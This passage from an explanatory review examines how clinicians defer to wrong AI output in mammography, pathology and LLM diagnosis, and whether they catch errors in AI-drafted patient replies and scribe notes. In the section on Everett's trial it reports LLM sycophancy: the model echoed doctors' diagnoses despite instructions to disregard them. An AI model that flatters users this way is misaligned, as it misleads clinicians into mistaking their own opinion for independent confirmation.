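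Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study of 12 radiologists who read 150 screening mammograms with and without another product, Transpara. Their sensitivity and reading time did not differ significantly. This doesn't contradict Taib's finding, because the sensitivity result averages over all the cancers, including those the AI found, while Taib and colleagues looked separately at cancers the AI missed.

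AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment with AI errors smaller than a missed cancer. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, 30% of which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had secretly moved by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after deciding, they abandoned a correct answer for the altered advice in 61 of 180 (34%). The second 180 seem to include readings in which the first answer was already wrong, so the radiologists probably abandoned more than 34% of their correct first answers.

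These percentages don't show how often radiologists defer to AI in ordinary work, because half the mammograms in the Milan study showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening. Pesapane and colleagues present the result as showing only the direction of the effect and that it can be changed.

### Confidence can change more than the answer

Four weeks after the first reading, Cîrlig and colleagues showed their ten residents the AI output alongside the residents' own earlier answers and let them revise those answers. The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' category and 80 moved further away.

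The residents changed their confidence about twice as often as their category, raising it in 372 readings and lowering it in 57. The share of readings they made with high confidence rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. In 325 readings, they changed their confidence but kept the same category. In 271 of those, they said this was because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement.

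This is an odd reason for keeping a first answer. It may mean that the AI had agreed with a resident who was unsure, which is a good reason to feel surer if the AI is usually right. But the software analysed only two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray of the breast. A resident who had noticed something in the three-dimensional images might have had little reason to feel reassured by the software.

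Exact agreement also understates how much the AI helped the residents. Of the breasts that experts had rated 4 or 5, the residents put 72.0% in those categories before seeing the AI output and 82.3% afterwards, with almost no increase in false alarms. This matters more than whether a resident can tell a 1 from a 2, because ratings of 4 and 5 lead to biopsies. As in Taib's study, there was no second reading without AI, so some of the improvement and extra confidence may have come from seeing the images again.

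The study doesn't give a rate of wrongful switching, because it doesn't separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. An 80-to-131 split between harmful and helpful changes is compatible with many different rates.

### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Such estimates help laboratories decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

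The experiment used a working AI program that made its own errors. It was very accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the rest, partly because some came from sources unlike its training data. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. That threshold is the minimum for one common type of DNA sequencing.

AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side of the threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Here too, the percentage is a share of all aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of cases, for example, experts made this mistake in at least 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right alone.

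The experts had a time limit for half the images. They did not switch from right to wrong more often under the limit, but when they made that switch, their estimates were further from the truth. Across the whole experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. The experts gave the AI more weight when they had a time limit, which narrowed the difference.

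That fits the worry about clinicians with long worklists, although earlier research is less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study outside medicine in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. This may be because advice only saves time if people accept it without checking, so someone who feels obliged to check it may find it quicker to ignore it.

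Experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but those who relied on it more were also more confident in the answers they gave with its help. When a supervisor asks pathologists how sure they are of a signed result, their answers may therefore reflect how much they trust the software.

### From 0.2% to about a third

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much more reassuring result in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. They developed PulmoFoundation, an AI model that analyses slides of lung tissue, and tested it with eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou. Each pathologist diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order, which gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists were more accurate with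 AI.

Guo and colleagues found that in 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%), a pathologist who was right without AI gave the AI's wrong answer when using it. But pathologists could have adopted an AI error only in the 120 readings where the AI was wrong.

| Diagnosis with AI, when the AI was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Same wrong answer as the AI, but right without AI | 12 |
| Same wrong answer as the AI, and also wrong without AI | 81 |
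| A different wrong answer | 1 |

Dividing by the number of AI errors gives 12 out of 120, or 10%. This still understates the rate of wrongful switching, because in at least 81 of these readings the pathologist was wrong without AI. At most 39 could have started with a correct unaided diagnosis (the 12, the 26 and the last one), so the rate is at least 12 out of 39, or 31%.

The same 12 mistakes can therefore be reported as 0.2%, 10% or at least 31%. The last figure is close to the 34% from Milan and the rough third implied by Goddard's study of British general practitioners, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The 120 readings cover only 15 different cases, because eight pathologists read each one. Some of the 12 mistakes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide.

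Guo and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, the pathologists' diagnosis matched its wrong answer 77.5% of the time, and they describe this as adopting the error. But in 81 of those 93 matching readings, the pathologists were also wrong without AI, so it's hard to attribute most of these errors to the AI. The AI and the pathologists tended to get the same cases wrong. Pathologists working alone were right in 83% of all readings, but in no more than a third of those where the AI was wrong.

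How much a human check can help depends on how many of the AI's errors the reader would catch alone. Taib's readers caught 71% of the software's missed cancers when they worked alone, so deferring to it made them miss many cancers they would otherwise have caught. The pathologists would have corrected few of PulmoFoundation's errors even if they had ignored its output.

They also made mistakes by rejecting correct AI readings, and in this trial these were far more common than mistakes from accepting wrong ones. With AI, they were 91.7% accurate and gave about 437 wrong diagnoses. The AI was wrong in 94 of these. In the other 340 or so, the AI had displayed the right answer and the pathologist chose a different one. Training these pathologists to be more sceptical of the AI might have made their diagnoses worse.

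### Does experience protect radiologists and pathologists?

One objection to these experiments is that they exaggerate the danger, because experts doing their own job with real tools would notice when the software was wrong. Several results support this. In Dratsch's study, when the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, while very experienced ones scored 1.2. In Milan, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of readings where the advice came first, while the two most experienced did so in 30.0%. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists with more years in the field relied less on AI.

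The clearest evidence that readers follow wrong AI results comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), which tested nine readers on scans of the brain's arteries. The study included false alarms, such as a normal variation in an artery that the AI had marked as an aneurysm (a bulge in the artery wall). Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the false alarms, that fell to 7 of 30. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced ones stayed at 19. The effect shrank with experience, though there seem to have been only three readers in each group.

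Taib's result suggests the opposite. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, were doing a task they knew well, and used a commercial product that had made the errors itself. Their sensitivity still fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers the product missed. The earlier CAD research also found harm among the best readers, who had the most to lose because they could find difficult cancers without help.

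The type of error may explain much of this disagreement. The aneurysm study tested false alarms, and the difference in Dratsch's bias scores was for suggestions that were too high. An expert who sees a mark on a normal artery can recognise that the artery is normal. But finding a cancer that the software left unmarked requires a search of the whole image, and expertise doesn't give the reader a reason to make one. The radiologist Paola Clauser noted the same contrast between false alarms and missed cancers in experienced readers in an editorial on Taib's study, described by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

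This explanation fits the earlier distinction between automation bias and complacency, but no one has tested it by giving the same experts both types of planted error and comparing them with a group that reads twice without AI. Taib's readers also had little experience using AI. With more practice, they might learn which cancers the software tends to miss, but they might also check less because they have seen it succeed so often.

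AI may both harm and help inexperienced clinicians more than experienced ones. In the PulmoFoundation trial, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 percentage points with AI, and senior pathologists by 4.4. Barring juniors from using AI because they defer to it too readily would also deny them this larger improvement.

None of these experiments quite tests experts at their real work, because the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. That could have made them less careful than usual, or they could have been more careful because researchers would score every case and no other patients were waiting. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the effect in ordinary practice. The evidence that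 wrong AI output misleads readers is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in mammography, brain imaging and pathology, with both planted and real errors.

Live ultrasound would be a useful further test because the operator both produces and interprets the images. With S-Detect, a Samsung program that classifies breast lumps, the operator freezes an image and selects the lump before the software assesses it. A poorly chosen image can therefore lead to a wrong output, which may seem to confirm the operator's own mistake. But an operator who doubts the output can move the probe and look again from another angle, which a radiologist with a finished mammogram can't do. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that no experiment has yet given them deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan.

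## Do clinicians catch errors in AI-written diagnoses, messages and notes?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a mammogram can look at that spot again, because the image and the mark are on the same screen. Text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, usually takes more work to check. If the model suggests that a patient with fever and joint pain has lupus, the doctor has to weigh the symptoms, the test results and the competing diagnoses, which is nearly as much work as making the diagnosis from scratch. *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

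Some errors in AI-written text are easy to spot, such as a drug allergy the patient never had, but a small shift in meaning is much harder to notice. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that they might stop a blood pressure drug if the readings stay low, and the draft note records a plan to stop it. The sentence looks normal, and only someone who remembers the conversation or checks a record of it can tell that it's wrong.

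How well clinicians check AI text may depend on how easily they can look up the facts. Most experiments on diagnosis put all the facts on one page. Visit notes are probably the hardest to check because the doctor may have only their memory of the visit to compare them with, yet the evidence on missed errors is weakest for these notes.

### Wrong advice on written cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, or rely on their usual sources. For half the doctors, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

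Doctors who received error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received recommendations containing errors. Their scores for diagnostic reasoning, which also covered the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed, averaged 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages combine the three cases with errors and the three without. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the doctors given flawed advice were right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. Using the trial's statistically adjusted difference instead gives about 54%.

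Some of the doctors who were right despite being given flawed advice may not have read it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% of the flawed-advice group did as well as the error-free group, the doctors who read the flawed advice were right only about half the time.

Like Dratsch's mammography experiment, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial also had no untrained group. The result shows that doctors can still be misled after a 20-hour course, but the course may have prevented some mistakes.

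Planted errors aren't necessarily easier to spot in a newer model's output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 trained physicians, researchers put errors into ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for three of six cases. Physicians who also saw accuracy ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. This suggests that doctors who saw only the recommendations missed errors they could have caught with a hint about where to look.

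Doctors may also reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If so, more scepticism would have lowered their scores.

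Doctors might tell good advice from bad more reliably if they can see the reasoning behind it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of physicians diagnosing radiology cases, found that explanations helped them identify and correct errors in the LLM's predictions. Although fluent text can hide a mistake, it can evidently also expose one, since a doctor may notice that the stated reasons don't fit the patient.

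### Does it matter who gives the first opinion?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, randomised 70 American physicians, nearly all specialists or trainees in internal medicine, to one of two ways of using a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. The system could show both groups a summary of where they and the AI agreed or disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

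| Measure | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with AI | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Sampled cases in which the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The doctor-first group scored 75% before seeing any AI output, and the AI alone averaged 87%. Both ways of working clearly helped. The three-point difference between them could easily be chance, because Everett and colleagues had enough participants to detect a ten-point difference but not a small one. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant.

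Everett's trial does not establish that showing the AI's opinion first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI was better than the doctors on average, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually gain. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement, especially when it came with an explanation. If doctors in Everett's trial did the same, the AI-first group could have scored lower had the AI been wrong more often.

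In the doctor-first group, the researchers could roughly estimate how often the AI did harm by comparing each doctor's answers before and after the doctor saw its output. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%), 11 of them by only one point out of four. This is good evidence that doctors using a fairly accurate model improve their answers far more often than they make them worse. Like Goddard's 5%, though, the 8% is a share of all cases, not the rate at which doctors wrongly switched answers.

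The AI was much more likely to list all of a doctor's diagnoses if the doctor had entered them first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers use such ratings to train the models.

This weakens one of the main advantages of two-pass reading. Mammography software gives the same output whatever the radiologist thinks, so a match between the two is some evidence that the radiologist is right. A doctor who types a diagnosis into an LLM and gets the same diagnosis back may just be seeing their own opinion reworded. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

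Some doctors did correct the AI. When it told one doctor that a patient had a fever, the doctor pointed out that the case description didn't say so. The patient felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The doctor could check this easily because the temperature was in the text they had just read.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information, and reported a sign of overreliance. A wrong suggestion at that stage could affect which questions the doctor asks, so the facts that would contradict it might never come up. Experiments with written cases can't detect this, because every doctor gets the same facts.

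### Drafted replies to patients

Many patients now write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals use LLMs to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated the review of these drafts with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies.

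The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) did not adequately correct the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited. These ranges seem to come from counting the results for each of the four drafts separately.

On the same reading, seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Another four to eight edited the draft but didn't adequately fix the error. A hospital that assumed every edited message had been checked would have missed these errors.

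The physicians' opinions of the drafts were also a poor guide to safety. Sixteen of the 20 agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 15 found them safe. For each error, at least 13 physicians failed to correct it, and they must have included at least eight who found the drafts safe.

We don't know how much the AI contributed to these mistakes, because all the physicians worked from its drafts and none wrote their own replies for comparison. The patients also weren't real. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years may notice a wrong statement about their medication without opening the chart, but one with 60 other messages to answer may be more careless than the volunteers were.

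*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. Most used simulated messages or messages with patients' details removed, but some hospitals tried the drafts in ordinary work. The results from these hospitals are more reassuring in one respect, because clinicians used few of the drafts. Almost all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent.

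Biro's figures don't show what share of AI errors reaches patients, because physicians don't use every draft. If physicians used one draft in five and missed 70% of the errors in those they used, 14% of all erroneous drafts would reach patients with the error intact. The share would be lower if physicians were better at rejecting faulty drafts than good ones.

However, the pilots don't show that clinicians catch most errors. Researchers commonly measured message length and how much of the text had changed, but a doctor can change much of a reply to make it shorter or friendlier. An edited draft can still be wrong, as Biro's study of physicians showed.

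We also can't tell from the time clinicians spend whether they catch errors. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which clinicians saved about 20 seconds per reply, and notes that reviewing and editing might offset longer-term gains. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, in which researchers used a tool to compare AI-generated replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than they would have spent writing it. Doctors might save little time because they check drafts carefully, or because they spend the time adjusting tone and length.

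### Notes written from a recording

Ambient scribes are AI systems that record a consultation and draft the visit note. They appeal to clinicians because many finish their notes in the evening. According to *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026), early studies suggest that clinicians who use scribes spend less time on notes.

*For the record*, a review of this technology, describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 appointments would spend an hour and a half a day editing. Whether this saves time depends on how long doctors took to write notes before, and whether they spend 4.5 minutes on each draft when patients are waiting.

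The best evidence that reviewers catch most errors comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a far better result than Biro's, and it contradicts the idea that people simply approve computer-written text without checking it.

Results from dictation may not carry over to ambient scribes. When speech recognition mishears a dictated word, the sentence often stops making sense, and the doctor who dictated it knows what it should say. An ambient scribe selects what to include and writes its own sentences, so an error can fit the rest of the note. *For the record* also found that significant errors persist in simulations of AI-drafted notes and that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

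A wider meta-analysis of clinicians working with LLMs, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It found that documentation quality improved but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. The error rates show that working with a clinician doesn't make AI text reliably accurate. They don't measure what share of the AI's errors the clinicians caught, because a reviewer could remove two-thirds of the errors from a very bad draft and still leave many.

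Preston and colleagues argue that clinician review is a fragile safeguard for these notes. Doctors can't check a note during the consultation, because the scribe hasn't written it yet and is meant to let them concentrate on the patient. They have to check it afterwards from memory, perhaps after several similar appointments. Most notes will look good enough, which gives doctors less reason to read the next one closely. A hospital that bought the scribe to save time may also implicitly expect doctors to review quickly.

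Writing a note can also help a doctor work out what is wrong with a patient. A doctor who has to explain in writing why a headache isn't dangerous may realise that they never asked about the patient's vision. If the draft already contains a tidy explanation, they may not notice the gap. Some of the loss could therefore occur even when every sentence in the draft is true, though this takes Preston's argument a little further than the paper does.

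All of this is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. Preston and colleagues cite research showing that wrong AI output makes clinicians perform worse, but that research covers diagnosis and medical images, not visit notes. They accept that review may work well in some circumstances, but argue that a hospital shouldn't rely on it just because it often succeeds. That is reasonable given how little anyone has measured.

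Researchers could test much of the argument directly. With patients' permission to keep the recordings, they could compare each signed note with what the doctor and patient said and count the errors in the draft that the doctor missed. They could also compare notes reviewed immediately with notes reviewed at the end of the day to see how much fading memory matters.

An error that survives review also becomes harder for anyone else to catch. If the note records "we might stop this drug" as a plan to stop it, the next doctor or the clerk who arranges the follow-up will see a clear instruction signed by a colleague. They weren't in the room, so they are even less likely to notice the mistake than the doctor who signed the note.

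## Do clinicians look less carefully at cases the AI has cleared?

A radiologist reading mammograms that software has already rated as normal will rarely find a cancer, much as a pilot monitoring a reliable autopilot will rarely see it fail. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. The software detects 90% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the healthy women. So it flags 54 women with cancer and 994 without, and clears the other 8,952, of whom six have cancer. A radiologist who reads only the cleared mammograms would see about one cancer in every 1,500, or one every three working weeks at 100 mammograms a day.

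If the radiologist detects 80% of the cancers in this pile, they will find about five of the six. If they detect one third, as people did in the 1993 monitoring experiment when the software's reliability stayed constant, they will find two. The 80% may be too high, because cancers that software misses can be hard for people to see too, and the one-third figure is a pessimistic case rather than a forecast. The difference is about three women in every 10,000. The radiologist would hardly notice it, because nearly every mammogram in the pile is normal.

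### Rare cancers are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without any software. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this at an American hospital by slipping 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added mammogram. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

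The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Someone reading in a clinic has interruptions and other work to finish, and may be more tired than a volunteer in a three-hour experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. This argument doesn't rule out interruptions, other work or fatigue.

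The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, they inspect less of the image before deciding that nothing is there, so they finish faster and miss more. They do this even when they could take longer.

Sorting by AI changes how common cancer is in each group of mammograms. In the invented example, cancer is nine times rarer among the cleared mammograms than in the whole group, and nearly nine times more common among the flagged ones. Evans compared a prevalence of 1% with one of 50%, and nobody knows how much it matters when something already rare becomes rarer still, so we can't infer that radiologists would miss nine times as many cancers in the cleared pile, or even twice as many. Evans and colleagues thought that the change from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect their readers.

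Radiologists' beliefs about how common cancer is in a set of cases may matter more than its actual prevalence. Jeremy Wolfe, one of Evans's co-authors, told Diagnostic Imaging that if software removed half of all mammograms, the prevalence of cancer in the rest would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He wondered whether readers would behave as if it had risen much further. Conversely, radiologists could behave as if cancer were rarer than it is if they take a "normal" label to mean that there is nothing left to find.

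### How a sorted list and AI marks move the threshold

Radiologists decide how suspicious a mammogram must look before they call a woman back. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues examined how AI marks and a high share of cancers affect that threshold. Three Swedish breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The radiologists who originally screened these women saw the usual small share of cancers.

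| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Nobody had told the study radiologists how many cancers to expect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised that cancer was common and unconsciously became more willing to recall patients. The original screeners were different people, so individual habits may explain some of the difference. But the study radiologists found more cancers even though, unlike the original screeners, they couldn't see biopsy histories or reported symptoms.

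AI made readers less willing to call a mammogram suspicious. With its output on the screen, individual readers dropped 168 of their earlier "suspicious" judgements and added only six new ones. Ordinary inconsistency should produce changes in both directions, so it can't explain this imbalance. Fifty-seven of the dropped judgements were about women who had cancer. Nearly all the reversals involved mammograms that the readers had rated 3 out of 5 for suspicion, and they seldom reversed a 4 or a 5. After discussing the flagged cases, the readers using AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

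This is partly good news, because the researchers had set the software to be about as cautious as an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and it moved the readers back towards that level. In real screening, where radiologists already clear 98% of healthy women, the shift would be much smaller. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this influence, which exchanges one type of error for another, from following bad advice in a way that adds errors of every type. They suggest that programmes might use the first kind deliberately to make radiologists more consistent.

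The study tested only the list with many cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues infer from its results that radiologists reading a low-risk list would become less ready to recall patients, which is reasonable given Evans's results.

People may also respond differently to an explicit all-clear than to no message. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 volunteers with no medical expertise search mammograms for simulated cancers, which appeared in 10% of the images. Some volunteers saw a message only when the software flagged a possible cancer. Others saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on those it did not flag. Volunteers relied on the software too much in all versions, but they missed fewer cancers when its warnings were definite and it displayed nothing on the other images. If radiologists react the same way, labelling images "normal"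 could lead to more missed cancers than leaving them unlabelled.

### Do radiologists spend less time on cleared mammograms?

Al-Bazzaz's readers took an average of 21 seconds per mammogram without AI and 13 seconds with it. The researchers didn't report times for cleared mammograms separately. In an earlier study they cite, reading time rose from 63 seconds without AI to 72 seconds with it.

In an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time for mammograms rose from 25 seconds when the software had marked nothing to 34 seconds when it had made four or more marks, according to AuntMinnie. The extra nine seconds may be the time needed to check the marks. To show that readers hurried through unmarked mammograms, the researchers would have to compare reading times for the same images with and without AI.

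The study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, which found no significant change in average sensitivity, also tracked where they looked. Its joint first author, Jessie Gommers, said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low AI scores had probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. With AI, they also spent longer looking at real tumours. *Sharper screening* reports that the average reading time barely changed, at 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without. The average could stay this steady even if radiologists shifted their attention from cleared mammograms to flagged ones.

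Gommers considers the danger fairly small because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. That is a good reason to expect few errors among cleared cases, but not to expect radiologists to catch them. The shift of attention is harmless only when the low score is right. These results also shouldn't be applied to other kinds of image without testing. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that AI marks changed reading time and how much of the lungs radiologists looked at, but concluded that reactions to AI vary between types of scan.

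### Cleared mammograms in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from ordinary care. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

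Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as "normal" in the worklist. One tab in the viewer showed only these, one after another, for faster reading. If a radiologist dismissed a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

Radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the AI had tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference must come from the images, because mammograms that software classifies as normal are often easy for a person to read. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times outside the viewer, so we don't know how long radiologists would have spent on the tagged mammograms without the tag.

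The numbers of cancers found provide some further evidence. The table covers only mammograms that the software rated as normal, with rates calculated from the published counts.

| | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by a panel of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,700) | 25 (1 in 4,300) |

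Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the other group's detection rate. This gap suggests weaker checking, but they sent just as many tagged mammograms to the panel as the other group did and recalled slightly more of the women, so they probably had not stopped questioning the tag.

A more likely explanation for at least part of the gap is that the AI group had fewer cancers to find. Radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before choosing a viewer, and the other viewers had better tools for examining suspicious images. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram may have switched to another viewer, which would move cancers out of the AI group. The counts are also so small that chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in twenty. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer,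 so the other radiologist's reading would have partly hidden any loss of attention.

The radiologists found 20 cancers in cases the AI had cleared, but without knowing how many they missed, we can't tell what share this was. Some of the missed cancers will have appeared in the following two or three years, which the published results don't cover.

Even perfect attention to these mammograms would find few cancers for the time spent. Reading all 154,891 once, at the mean time of 39 seconds each, takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours per cancer found, and German screening requires two readings. Radiologists recalled about 95 women for each cancer in this group, compared with about seven across the whole AI group. A radiologist who spends less time on these mammograms may be using their attention sensibly, which is consistent with Moray and Inagaki's objection to the word "complacency".

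### Good results from the pair

Overall, screening in PRAIM found more cancers with AI than without it, an estimated 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted these estimates for which radiologists chose to use AI and for the software's ratings. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). The software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists looked at each image first without the software's marks and then with them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

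*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were too small to see at screening, and radiologists overlooked others.

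Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, just inside the 20% rise the researchers had set as the limit for calling AI no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

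These are excellent results for women who attend screening, but we would also expect them if radiologists hardly checked the cleared mammograms. The invented example shows why. Its table assumes that the radiologist recalls all 54 women with cancer whom the software flagged.

| Who finds the cancers | Found among the 6 cleared | Total found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, detecting 80% | – | 48 (80%) |
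| AI plus a radiologist who finds none of the cleared cancers | 0 | 54 (90%) |
| AI plus a radiologist who finds a third of them | 2 | 56 (93%) |
| AI plus a radiologist who finds 80% of them | 4.8 | 58.8 (98%) |

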